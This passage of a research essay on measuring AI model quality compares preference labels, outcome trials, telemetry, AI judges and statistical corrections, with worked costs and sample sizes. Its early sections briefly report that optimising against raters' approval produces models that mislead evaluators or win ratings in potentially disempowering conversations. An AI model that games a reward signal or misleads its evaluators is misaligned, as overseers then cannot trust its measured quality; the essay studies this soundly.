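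They tested the formula over that range, again with a large reward model in place of people, and the formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gains. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several cases, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root. The pattern remained when random noise changed a third of the labels.

In all three studies, the judge that supplied the labels or win rates also defined what counted as a good answer. The studies therefore measure how far optimisation drifts from raters' judgments, but not any gap between those judgments and real results. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Buying more labels can reduce the drift, but a reward model that copied raters perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

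In the shopping experiments, the gap between ratings and results was larger when training optimized harder for ratings. An online method, in which the assistant kept writing new answers for a reward model to score, ended with a utility of −0.71, while a method that trained the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons ended at −0.51. Satisfaction was almost the same for both.

Ratings from real users may create similar pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because they might distort a user's beliefs or decisions, had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. The study did not measure whether users came to harm, so it shows what such ratings would reward but not how large the bias is.

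### When ratings are enough

The evidence supports the view that many ratings need no outcome trial to back them up, if the rater checks the answer thoroughly. Liang and colleagues' participants told the two assistants apart once they knew what they had bought. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, it gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often.

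People who can run a program may still check it poorly. Even before training, the students in that study misjudged 31% of programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34 for each problem. At $60 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $10, and the 40-minute review assumed in the earlier trial example costs $40. The cheaper check may be good enough to compare two versions that make similar mistakes. It is riskier once a model has been trained on the results of such checks, because the new version may have learned to make the mistakes they miss.

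A second reply is that satisfaction is sometimes the goal. If someone asks for a bedtime story or a friendlier tone, there may be no better measure of success than whether they like it, and expert judgments of quality are then the proxy. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) finds that automatic quality scores for AI-written summaries in search results generally correlate only weakly with the satisfaction users report. When satisfaction is the goal, a developer who replaced users' ratings with quality scores would add bias.

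*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that the assistants that best maintained accurate answers under pressure were not necessarily the ones users rated most highly. But the researchers measured accuracy on benchmarks and collected ratings in discussions of opinions and in writing tasks. Users may have been rating tone in conversations where accuracy hardly mattered, so the result does not show that they prefer wrong answers.

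Satisfaction also changes over time. Shoppers who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings were much less satisfied once they learned what they had bought. If the developer wants customers to be happy with their purchases, a rating given before they learn this is still a proxy.

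## How do the three kinds of feedback compare on the same question?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether version B is better than version A and can afford only one kind of feedback. For a fair comparison, each kind should meet the standard used earlier for trials, 5% significance and 80% power. The number of observations needed is then 2.8² = 7.84 times the variance, divided by the square of the difference to be detected.

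### Sample sizes, prices and waiting times

Assume that B's improvement would show up as 55% of the vote in preference labels, as a success rate of 65% against 60% in a trial, or as an acceptance rate of 30.5% against 30% in telemetry. A vote near a tie has a variance of 0.25, so the number of labels is

7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

A trial produces a separate result for each version, and the two variances add up:

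7.84 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025 = 1,466 tasks with each version

For telemetry, the same formula gives

7.84 × (0.305 × 0.695 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.005² = 7.84 × 0.422 / 0.000025 ≈ 132,000 suggestions with each version

An accepted suggestion is about as noisy a measure as a completed task. Telemetry needs 90 times as many observations as outcome trials because the difference to detect is a tenth as large, and the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of that difference.

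The prices below come from the earlier coding examples: $14 for a programmer's comparison of two pieces of code, $200 for a pair of one-hour tasks with a review of each, and $40,000 for one A/B test at a company that runs 100 a year.

| | Preference labels | Outcome trial | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference to detect (assumed) | 55% of votes against 45% | 65% success against 60% | 30.5% acceptance against 30% |
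| Independent observations | 784 | 1,466 per version | 132,000 per version |
| Price (partly assumed) | $14 per label | $200 per pair of tasks | $40,000 per test |
| Cost | $11,000 | $293,000 | $40,000 |
| Time to an answer, after set-up | About a day | About three weeks | At least a week |

The times also depend on assumptions. The labels take about 120 hours of rating, including the comparisons the developer has to throw away, so 20 raters could finish in six hours each. The trial takes 2,932 hours of programming, which 100 programmers could finish in about three weeks at ten hours a week each. Recruiting the programmers could easily take longer.

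Traffic determines how long telemetry takes. Cursor's autocomplete could collect enough suggestions in minutes, but a product with 10,000 suggestions a day would need 26 days. A team with users outside the test does better to enrol more of them than to run the test longer. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that multiplying a test's traffic by some factor adds at least as much statistical power as multiplying its duration by the same factor, because a longer test measures many of the same people again.

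If each user contributes 20 suggestions, and any two from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 2.9 times as many suggestions as it would if they were independent, or about 384,000 per version.

Prices vary so much within each kind of feedback that the ranking by cost could easily change. The same 784 labels would cost under $1,000 for short chat answers and $186,000 for expert documents. The trial would cost about $1 million at $700 per pair, a price based on METR's 2025 rates.

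### Why the table is not yet a fair comparison

The comparison that makes labels look 27 times cheaper than the trial sets 5 points of the vote against 5 points of task success. These are different quantities, and nothing in the table shows that they describe the same improvement.

In the coding example, a version whose success rate was 10 points higher got 5 more points of the vote. At that rate, an improvement from 60% to 65% success would raise the vote share by only 2.5 points, to 52.5%. Detecting this takes four times as many labels, about 3,100, and costs $44,000. The labels are still cheaper, but by a factor of less than 7.

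If a proxy moves by b points for each one-point change in success, the number of observations needed to detect a given difference in success is proportional to 1/b². The acceptance figures in the table assume that b is 0.1, but its true value is unknown and matters more to the comparison than any of the prices. If b were 0.4, so that acceptance rose by 2 points, the developer would need about 8,400 suggestions per version, compared with 3.3 million if b were 0.02.

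To estimate b, the developer needs past pairs of versions for which it has both the vote and the success rates, so collecting more labels isn't enough. Each pair gives only one point on the line that relates votes to success, however many tasks went into measuring it.

Joint data is expensive to collect from scratch. Suppose a developer has ten past pairs of versions, that the vote lead was typically 2.5 points, and that a trial measured each difference in success with a standard error of 3 points. Each trial needs about 500 pairs of tasks, so the ten cost about $1 million. If the true conversion is 2 points of success per point of the vote, the developer's estimate of it has a standard error of

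3 / (2.5 × √10) = 0.38

A 5-point lead in the vote then translates to 10 points of success, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 14. The interval would be that wide even if the votes were perfectly precise and the relationship were the same for every version. A developer is unlikely to pay for this to settle one comparison. It makes more sense to save the votes and telemetry from every trial the company runs anyway and reuse the conversion.

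An error in b changes the estimated size of an improvement but not its direction. A developer who only has to choose between A and B can therefore tolerate a rough conversion, as long as the labels aren't biased toward one version.

### The break-even point

Suppose they are biased, and that after conversion the labels mislead by 3 percentage points of success. Even with unlimited labels, the mean squared error can't fall below 0.03² = 0.0009. An unbiased trial with n tasks per version has a mean squared error of 0.4675 / n, which reaches the same level at

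n = (σ_A² + σ_B²) / bias² = 0.4675 / 0.0009 ≈ 519

A trial with about 519 tasks per version, costing $104,000, is as accurate as an unlimited number of labels, and every further task makes it more accurate. The table's figure of 1,466 is higher because reliably detecting a 5-point difference requires a typical error smaller than the 3 points that 519 tasks give.

The 3 points stand for the typical size of an error whose direction the developer doesn't know, since it could subtract a known bias.

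Nobody buys unlimited labels, so a more useful comparison gives both methods the same budget. Let c_L and c_T be the cost per unit of signal from labels and from the trial. With a budget C, the labels have a mean squared error of c_L / C + bias², and the trial has c_T / C. These are equal when

C = (c_T − c_L) / bias²

At the prices in the table, c_T is $200 × 0.4675 = $93.50 and c_L is $14 × 1.0 = $14, so with a 3-point bias the break-even budget is about $88,000. The labels are more accurate than the trial below that budget and less accurate above it.

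| Bias of the labels, in points of success | Tasks per version that match unlimited labels | Break-even budget at $200 per pair of tasks | Break-even budget at $700 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,675 | $795,000 | $3.1 million |
| 3 | 519 | $88,000 | $348,000 |
| 5 | 187 | $32,000 | $125,000 |
| 10 | 47 | $8,000 | $31,000 |

Because the formula squares the bias, a developer who halves it can spend four times as much on labels before a trial becomes better value. That may be a good reason to pay for more careful raters.

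If c_T is smaller than c_L, the trial is better than labels at every budget, even if the labels are unbiased. This happens when tasks are short or labels are expensive. At $20 per pair of short tasks, a unit of signal from the trial costs $9.35. An expert label at $237 with the same conversion rate would cost $237 per unit of signal, more than twice the cost per unit from a trial at $200 per pair.

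The formula fits telemetry less well, because the developer pays $40,000 whatever the size of the test. With a million suggestions per version and b at 0.1, the random error is about 0.65 points of success, so nearly all the remaining error is bias. The same $40,000 would buy 200 pairs of tasks, with a typical error of 4.8 points, or 2,857 labels, with a typical error of 3.5 points if their bias is 3. Telemetry therefore has the smallest error of the three for that money if its bias is below about 3.5 points.

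With b at 0.1, that converts back to only 0.35 points of acceptance, and a slightly faster response could easily move acceptance by that much without improving the code. Conversion magnifies both the bias and the noise of a proxy. Telemetry is even worse for a small product with 5,000 suggestions per version, because the random error alone is about 9 points.

Mean squared error is a stricter standard than picking the right version. If B is 5 points better, a 3-point bias won't reverse the result, and the developer will usually pick the right version from the labels. Bias is more dangerous when the versions are close. Suppose A and B are equally good at the task, but the bias adds 1.5 points to B's vote. With 784 labels, the developer will find a statistically significant difference about 13% of the time instead of 5%. With 3,136 labels this rises to 39%, and with 10,000 to 85%. A significance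 test accounts only for random error, so a bigger sample makes this mistake more likely.

### Interleaving and A/B tests

All these conversion rates are invented, but search and streaming companies have measured something similar. They have tested the same pairs of ranking algorithms both by letting each user choose between the two versions' results and by running an ordinary A/B test.

The side-by-side method, called *interleaving*, merges two ranked lists into one. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a coin flip decides which algorithm goes first. Each algorithm then supplies its highest-ranked home that isn't yet on the merged list. If the two homes differ, both go onto the list as a competing pair, and a booking counts as a win for the algorithm that supplied the home.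 If they are the same, the home goes on the list and neither algorithm gets credit for it. The analysis counts how many users favored each algorithm.

This removes a lot of noise. *Evaluation in Recommender Systems* explains that a few heavy viewers account for much of Netflix's viewing time, so an A/B test can mislead if slightly more of them land in one group. With interleaving, every viewer sees both algorithms' suggestions and counts equally. DoorDash, a food delivery company, makes the same point about hunger, which affects whether people order but doesn't change as one person looks at two restaurants on the same screen.

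Interleaving can also enlarge the difference itself. In a merged list, a user who finds a good item from A may stop before reaching B's items, which raises A's score relative to B's. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) proves that interleaving makes fewer errors than an A/B test if users' decisions to leave depend on how relevant the items are.

The savings are large. *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons* (Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, 2015) compared the two methods in 38 paired experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) did so in ten.

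| Company | Source | How many times less data interleaving needed | Agreement with A/B tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Schuth and colleagues | 10 to 100 | From chance to 76%, depending on the metric; up to 87% after calibration |
| Amazon | Bi and colleagues | About 60 | Same winner in 10 of 10; correlation 0.89 |
| Airbnb | Zhang and colleagues | About 50 | Same direction in 82% of 29 pairs; correlation 0.6 |
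| Netflix | *Evaluation in Recommender Systems* | About 100 (1,000 users against 100,000) | Very strong correlation |
| DoorDash | DoorDash | 34 to 109 | No figure |

DoorDash reports factors of 282 to 545 after also discarding cases where users didn't engage or the two lists were too similar to compare. Schuth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of five tests that found a factor of 145.

Telemetry records are nearly free, so the main benefit of interleaving is speed, though it also exposes fewer users to a bad version. Spotify's *What is Interleaving?* reports that interleaving evaluates a change in hours or days instead of weeks. Airbnb engineers tested a deliberately bad algorithm that moved a random home to the top of the list. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the damage from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic.

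Interleaving's agreement with A/B tests is less impressive than its speed. If Airbnb's correlation of 0.6 held for future algorithms, the typical error in predicting an A/B result from even a perfectly precise interleaving result would be √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the error without it. Random error in the A/B tests accounts for some of that, so the underlying relationship is probably stronger. Still, the 50-fold reduction in users is for detecting a preference, not for measuring the effect on bookings.

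The results from Amazon show that a sensitive method can reach statistical significance and still pick the wrong winner. Suppose B copies A's list but inserts one new product in second place, which pushes the products below it down by one. A simple scoring rule credits each product to whichever algorithm ranked it higher, so A may get credit for three products and B for one. A customer clicking at random would then appear to prefer A by three to one. This rule picked the wrong winner in three of the ten experiments, and in two of those it reached statistical significance with less data than the corrected method. Bi and colleagues corrected the rule by dividing each algorithm's credit by its share of the opportunities to earn credit.

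Schuth and colleagues used joint data to improve the conversion. Their A/B metrics included whether users clicked a result that seemed to satisfy them and how quickly they found it, while standard interleaving just counted clicks. They adjusted the credit given to different clicks until the interleaving results predicted the A/B results, and the adjusted rules also worked on experiments not used for tuning. Few AI developers are likely to have close to 38 outcome trials for calibration. *How Well Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models* uses even more joint data, comparing cheap offline metrics with customers' live preferences across 114 ranking models.

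### How far the analogy goes

Preference labels resemble interleaving because one person sees both versions' work, which is partly why they need so few observations. But seeing both versions can create a preference that would not affect behavior if people saw only one. DoorDash gives the example of a job applicant who would always choose a salary of $100,000 over $50,000, but might accept $50,000 if it were the only offer.

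Airbnb saw this with an algorithm that gave up a little booking appeal to serve another goal. Interleaving showed a significant loss because users who saw both algorithms' homes side by side picked the more attractive ones from the old algorithm. In the A/B test, where users saw only one algorithm's list, bookings were unchanged. Similarly, raters might consistently choose the tidier of two programs even if programmers given only the other one would finish their work just as well.

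A merged list also takes the user almost no extra effort, since people scan several results anyway. An assistant's answer is harder to merge with another. The user has to read both, and the developer has to generate both. If the assistant is an agent that edits files for an hour, the user would have to review two sets of changes. Short code completions are the most similar to search results, which is why Copilot Arena could collect votes in the editor.

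Interleaving misses some differences. If B gives better results but takes 40% longer, a user who waits for both can't penalize B for the delay. DoorDash therefore recommends a parallel A/B test to catch slowdowns. Interleaving also can't measure long-term effects, because every user has had both versions.

Airbnb's engineers kept some of the savings without mixing the lists. Each user sees only one algorithm's results, but the system also computes the list the other would have shown. When the user books a home, the engineers check which algorithm ranked it higher, treating differences of up to two places as a tie. The main metric needed about one-fifteenth of the traffic of an A/B test, and its correlation with A/B results was 0.65. This works because the same home can appear on both lists. But two assistants rarely write the same answer, so a user's reaction to A's answer is weak evidence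 of how they would have reacted to B's.

The most important difference is what the user's choice measures. A booking is close to what Airbnb ultimately wants, yet Airbnb still needed an A/B test to find out whether bookings would rise. A vote for a program is further from the goal of working code, so preference labels may well agree with outcome trials less often than interleaving agrees with A/B tests.

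## How should a fixed budget be split between cheap and accurate feedback?

A developer can score many cases with a cheap, biased method, measure a few of them with an expensive, accurate one, and use those few to correct the rest. The saving depends mainly on how well the two measurements agree case by case, and it is often much smaller than one would expect from the difference in price.

### Correcting a cheap signal with a random subset

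Suppose the developer wants to know what share of version B's programs are correct. It costs $40 per program for a reviewer to determine this, and almost nothing for an AI judge to guess. The judge passes every correct program but also a third of the faulty ones. If 70% of the programs are correct, it passes 80%, an upward bias of 10 percentage points.

The developer runs the judge on 10,000 programs. It then picks another 400 at random and gets both the judge's score and a reviewer's score for each. The *difference estimator* combines them:

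estimate = average cheap score on the 10,000 + average of (accurate score − cheap score) on the 400

On average, the first term is 80% and the second is −10 points, which gives the correct 70%. The judge's bias raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out regardless of its size or cause. This works only if the 400 programs are a random sample. If reviewers picked short programs, on which the judge made fewer mistakes, the correction would be too small.

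With N cheap scores and n checked cases, the estimate has the following variance, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain:

variance = variance of cheap scores / N + variance of (accurate − cheap) / n

The judge's scores have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between the two scores is −1 for 10% of programs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the reviewers' scores. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.16 / 10,000 + 0.09 / 400 = 0.00024, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The 400 reviews alone would give a standard error of 2.3 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 870 reviews.

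*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older statistical methods that subtract a related quantity with a known average. When the cheap score comes from a machine learning model, statisticians now call the method *prediction-powered inference*. The cheap score could also be a thumbs-up, a preference label or a record of whether the user kept an edit.

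Every checked case needs both the cheap and the accurate measurement. This is easy for a logged coding session, because an expert can review the finished code afterwards. In an outcome trial, the developer has to record the cheap signal while the trial runs. If paid participants accept faulty edits less often than real users do, the trial will understate the bias in the logs.

Comparing versions A and B requires a separate correction for each, since the judge may overrate one more than the other. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key for a yes-or-no test. If every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong, each of those extra correct answers counts as a mistake, and the best model ranks last.

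### The best share of cases to measure accurately

Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how many cases to check. Let c_g be the price of a cheap score and c_h the price of an accurate measurement. Let V be the variance of the accurate outcome and m the average squared difference between the cheap score and the outcome. If the score and the outcome are each either 0 or 1, m is the share of cases on which they disagree.

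Every case gets a cheap score, and each has the same probability p of an accurate measurement. A case then costs c_g + p × c_h on average and contributes a variance of V − m + m/p. The cost per unit of signal is the product:

(c_g + p × c_h) × (V − m + m/p)

A high p makes each case expensive. A low p leaves few cases on which to measure the cheap signal's errors, so the term m/p grows. The product is smallest at

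p = √[(c_g / c_h) × m / (V − m)]

If m is at least V × c_h / (c_h + c_g), the developer should drop the cheap signal and measure everything accurately. When the accurate measurement is much more expensive, this threshold is close to V. V is the average squared error from giving every case the overall average score, so a cheap signal must have a lower error than that to be useful.

Suppose a cheap score costs $1, an accurate measurement costs $50, and half of all cases succeed, so V = 0.25. The threshold is then 0.245. A judge that is wrong about a quarter of the cases isn't worth $1 per score, at least if the developer uses its scores without adjusting them. The table shows what $10,000 buys with two better judges.

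| | Accurate measurement only | With a cheap signal, m = 0.15 | With a cheap signal, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases measured accurately | 100% | 17% | 7% |
| Cases measured accurately | 200 | 179 | 156 |
| Cases with a cheap score | 0 | 1,035 | 2,205 |
| Typical error | 3.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Cost of a typical error of 3.5 points | $10,000 | $7,500 | $3,300 |

The cheap signal saves 25% if it is wrong 15% of the time and 67% if it is wrong 5% of the time. Even at the 5% error rate, 78% of the money goes to accurate measurement, because measuring 7% of the cases at $50 each costs more than all the cheap scores combined.

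A lower price for the cheap signal helps less than one might expect. With the best p, the cost as a fraction of the accurate-only cost is

(√(m/V) + √[(c_g / c_h) × (1 − m/V)])²

If the cheap signal is free, the second term is zero and only m/V remains. This is 60% for the judge with m = 0.15, so that judge can save at most 40%, and 20% for the judge with m = 0.05. Halving the first judge's error rate to 7.5% while still paying $1 per score would save 56%, more than the original judge would save if it were free. The developer needs accurate measurements to correct the cheap signal's errors, and only a more accurate cheap signal reduces how many are needed.

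The developer can often reduce m by rescaling the cheap scores. If a judge is right 85% of the time whether it passes or fails a program, a pass should count as 0.85 and a fail as 0.15, instead of 1 and 0. This reduces m from 0.15 to 0.1275 and raises the saving from 25% to 34%. After rescaling, even the judge that is wrong a quarter of the time saves 12%. With the best rescaling, m/V equals 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the cheap scores and the outcome.

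Adding a free, rescaled signal can do harm when the developer has few accurate measurements, because the developer has to learn the scale from them and may choose badly. In theory, the developer could avoid this harm by giving the signal a weight of zero. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates how strong the correlation, r, must be for the combination to beat accurate measurements alone. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, r must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of accurate measurements. This minimum is 0.2 with 27 accurate measurements and 0.5 with six.

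Some of the AI judges described earlier are worth less under these formulas. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time. If votes are evenly split and the grader errs equally in both directions, r is 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32, and even a free grader saves at most 10% of the expert labels. It therefore offers very little to a developer who wants protection against systematic errors, although it looked like good value when its errors were assumed to be random. On the objective criteria in *MKA*, where the AI grader agreed with experts 96% of the time, the same calculation gives a saving of up to 85%.

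### Judges that are no better than the model

A judge tends to help least with evaluating a developer's newest model, which is where developers most want help. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. Then V is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and m is 0.10, so by the rule above the developer should ignore the judge's unscaled scores.

With rescaling, the judge's value depends on which mistakes it makes. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time is most useful if it flags every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones. Then r² is 0.44, and 100 accurate measurements combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 180 without it. If the judge instead misses half of the wrong answers and flags an equal number of correct ones, its agreement rate is still 90%, but the 100 measurements are only as precise as 125. A judge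 that passed a random 90% of answers would still agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no overall bias, but it would give no information about which answers are correct.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, r² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy. The judge can then at most halve the number of true labels needed, even if its scores are free and unlimited. They also prove that no unbiased method does better than the rescaled difference estimator if the developer chooses which cases to check uniformly at random and uses only the scores.

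They calculated the best possible saving on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the judge's answers replaced the answer key. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 replaced experts who compared pairs of answers. The saving was less than half in nearly every case, and often much less on MMLU. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a weak model that much stronger models judged on MMLU. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict increased the saving, but it stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

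The limit is looser when checking is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, its scores could in principle reduce the number of true labels needed tenfold. The limit also doesn't apply directly to a close contest between two versions, because each wins about half the time and almost any useful judge agrees with the true labels more often than that. The savings still depend on how well the judge's scores correlate with the true labels. In an evenly split contest, the judge has to agree with the true labels more than 85% of the time to save over half of them.

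Dorner and colleagues point out that their result covers human raters as well as AI judges. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues misjudged 31% of programs. If equally unreliable evaluators checked a model that gets more than 69% of programs right, using their verdicts could at most halve the number of careful reviews needed.

### Sending hard cases to the accurate measurement

So far, every case has had the same chance of getting an accurate measurement. If the cheap signal is less reliable on some cases than on others, the developer can save more by checking those cases more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of checking a case should be proportional to the square root of the cheap signal's expected squared error on it. The developer should check every case whose expected error is above some threshold.

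To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each correction by the chance that the case would be checked. A case that had a 5% chance of being checked represents 20 similar cases, so its correction counts 20 times.

In the example with m = 0.15, suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the easy half of the cases and 29% of the hard half. The best plan is to measure 4% of the easy cases and 24% of the hard ones. This saves 47%, compared with 25% when every case has the same chance of being measured. If the judge were wrong 15% of the time on both halves, measuring one half more often than the other would save nothing extra.

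The researchers tested the method on existing datasets where they already had both scores for every case. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Both scores came from models rather than people. The expensive score was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap score came from a small model that the researchers had trained to predict such verdicts on comparisons of other models.

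Targeting reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the accurate-only budget. The researchers also tested it on only the easiest and hardest quarters of the comparisons, as judged by the cheap model's confidence. On this subset, targeting needed about 50% of the accurate-only budget, but its advantage over uniform checking was much larger. These savings come from favourable cases, because the cheap model imitated the expensive one.

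Results with human labels were weaker. On a dataset of answers that had to be both correct and supported by a document, combining the scores helped, but targeting the checks was little better than checking uniformly. On a dataset of summaries, the cheap rater was so inaccurate that even perfect knowledge of its errors helped only slightly.

Targeting also has a cold-start problem. To choose which cases to check, the developer needs to know where the cheap signal fails, but it learns this from accurate measurements it hasn't bought yet. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly relied on the cheap model's own confidence. If the model gives a probability g that an answer is good, and its probabilities are accurate, the expected squared error of that probability is g(1 − g). This is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and about 0.05 when g is 0.95.

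The estimate stays unbiased but becomes much noisier when the cheap model is confident and wrong. A judge's preference for tidy formatting, for example, could easily make it confident about the wrong answer. The developer might give such a case a 4% chance of being checked, and if it is checked, the error counts 25 times. When the researchers let the method use the cheap model's true errors, it often did far better than with estimated ones, so better estimates of confidence could help a lot. Until a developer has them, uniform checking is the safer choice.

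### Combining more than two kinds of feedback

A developer can collect telemetry on every case, correct it with preference labels on a subset, and correct the labels with outcome trial results on a smaller subset. Cowen-Breen and colleagues treat this as one of many possible plans. Their method calculates how many cases should get each combination of measurements to make the estimate as precise as the budget allows. In tests with AI judges of different prices, it used mostly cheap judges when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by choosing the combination separately for each case.

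Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask in *Labels or Preferences?* when preferences are worth buying alongside true labels. In their set-up, two AI models have already predicted the outcome of every case for free. For each case, the developer can buy either a preference, which shows which prediction is closer to the truth, or the true outcome, which costs ρ times as much.

The AI predictions leave some variance in the outcome unexplained. A true label removes all of it for that case, and a preference removes part of it. For estimating an average, the best plan includes preferences if

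ρ > (variance removed by a true label) / (variance removed by a preference)

Suppose the predictions leave a variance of 0.15. A preference label would reduce this by 0.03, to 0.12, while the true label would remove all of it, which is five times as much. If a preference label costs $14 and a true label costs $100, the cost ratio ρ is about 7. This is greater than 5, so the developer should buy some preference labels.

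Preference labels that meet that condition may still save little money. If there are far more cases than the developer can afford to label, the variance formula implies a saving of less than 1% in this example. At a price ratio of 50, the saving is 10%. Even if preferences were free, it could not exceed 0.03 / 0.15 = 20%, because the limit depends on how much information the cheap signal carries, as it does with the AI judge.

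Preferences can't completely replace true labels. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero, unless the preferences contain all the information in the true labels. For example, if one model predicts a score of 12 and the other predicts 15, a developer who learns that 12 is closer still can't tell whether the true score is 3 or 13.

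The experiment with real data estimated how politeness relates to hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" in 5,512 requests that people had posted on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Five people had rated the politeness of each request on a scale from 1 to 25, and their average rating was treated as the true value. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the predictions.

The researchers used 1,000 requests to plan the purchases and another 2,000 to make the estimate, and repeated this 100 times. They set the price of a true score at 20 to 200 times that of a preference. Mixing true scores with preferences gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, whether or not the estimate from true scores also used the AI predictions. Using the requests' features to choose which ones to label narrowed the intervals a little further. The 90% intervals contained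 the right answer about 90% of the time.

But the researchers computed these preferences from the true scores, by checking which prediction was closer, rather than collecting them from people. The preferences therefore had no bias of their own and no random errors, unlike labels from human raters. A developer who buys the true label in this set-up also gets the preference at no extra cost, because it can be computed from the label.

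With real raters, the developer would need both the preference and the true outcome for the same cases to learn how the two are related. It could then correct for the raters' bias as it would an AI judge's, but each preference would remove less variance and the true labels would cost slightly more. The experiment is good evidence that the allocation method works with accurate preferences, but it does not show how much biased ones would save.

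### Pilots, fixed costs and data that expires

All these plans depend on quantities such as V and m, which the developer must estimate. In several of their tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues began by measuring 200 cases accurately. At $50 each, such a pilot costs $10,000. The results still count towards the final estimate, but the developer pays full price for them.

Suppose the developer wants a standard error of 2.5 points, which would cost $20,000 with accurate measurements alone. The pilot provides half of the necessary precision, so the cheap signal can reduce the cost of only the other half. The total saving falls from 25% to 13% with m = 0.15, and from 67% to 34% with m = 0.05. For a standard error of 1 point, which would otherwise cost $125,000, the pilot provides a much smaller share of the precision, and the savings are 23% with m = 0.15 and 62% with m = 0.05.

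Dong and colleagues leave the pilot out of their final estimate, which they acknowledge wastes information. The pilot in their politeness experiment had 1,000 true scores, a large number for an estimate based on 2,000 other requests. If the pilot counted towards the budget, their method would compare less favourably with spending everything on true scores.

A developer that evaluates every release can avoid most of this cost by taking V and m from the previous one. Angelopoulos and colleagues got their largest improvements using settings from comparisons of other models. A wrong guess doesn't waste much money. If the developer plans for m = 0.05 and the true value is 0.15, it checks 7% of cases instead of 17% and saves 19% instead of 25%. The bigger problem is that the standard error is over 50% larger than planned, so the developer has to calculate the error bars from the new data and may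 have to buy more data.

A developer that only has to choose between A and B may not need to fix the number of measurements in advance. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) limits the probability of each of the two possible wrong conclusions. Within those limits, it minimises the worst-case expected cost of data, AI scores and human labels, sending cases to people only when needed.

Fixed costs can also cancel the saving. If the cheap signal costs $10,000 to build and test, a 25% saving covers that only when accurate measurement alone would cost more than $40,000. With a 67% saving, the threshold is about $15,000. Fixed costs of accurate measurement can make a cheap signal unnecessary. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, preparing the cases probably cost far more than paying the participants. Once a developer has paid for such cases, the simplest way to gain precision is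 to recruit more people.

Accurate measurements lose their value when the model changes. A review of version A's code doesn't show how much the judge overrates version B's, so each release needs new checks. Keeping those checks comparable can be difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on decisions that executives face, relied on expert evaluators. The paper reports that adding newer models becomes less and less feasible as access to those experts declines, and that a new group would give different scores. Eventually the whole study would have to be repeated.

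The cheap signal can deteriorate too. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older, weaker models to train three models to judge which of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem was correct. They trained each judge with three methods, and in all nine cases the judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

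The difference estimator stays unbiased with a less accurate judge as long as the developer checks a random sample of the new version's answers. But a less accurate judge raises m, so the developer needs more of these checks just as the old ones expire. The problem is worse when the accurate result takes months to arrive, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The developer would have to predict the result from early signals, for instance with a surrogate index.

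## Can early signals stand in for results that arrive late?

A *surrogate index* is a prediction of a late outcome from early signals, used in place of that outcome. A developer might use data from users' first week to predict how many will still use the product after 90 days, then compare versions on that prediction.

*Adaptive experiments with observational data* (Kawato, 2026) explains that the method combines two datasets. Old records link early behaviour to the late outcome, and a new experiment measures how a change affects early behaviour. Neither dataset has to include the change, the early behaviour and the late outcome together.

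### Predicting a 90-day result from the first week

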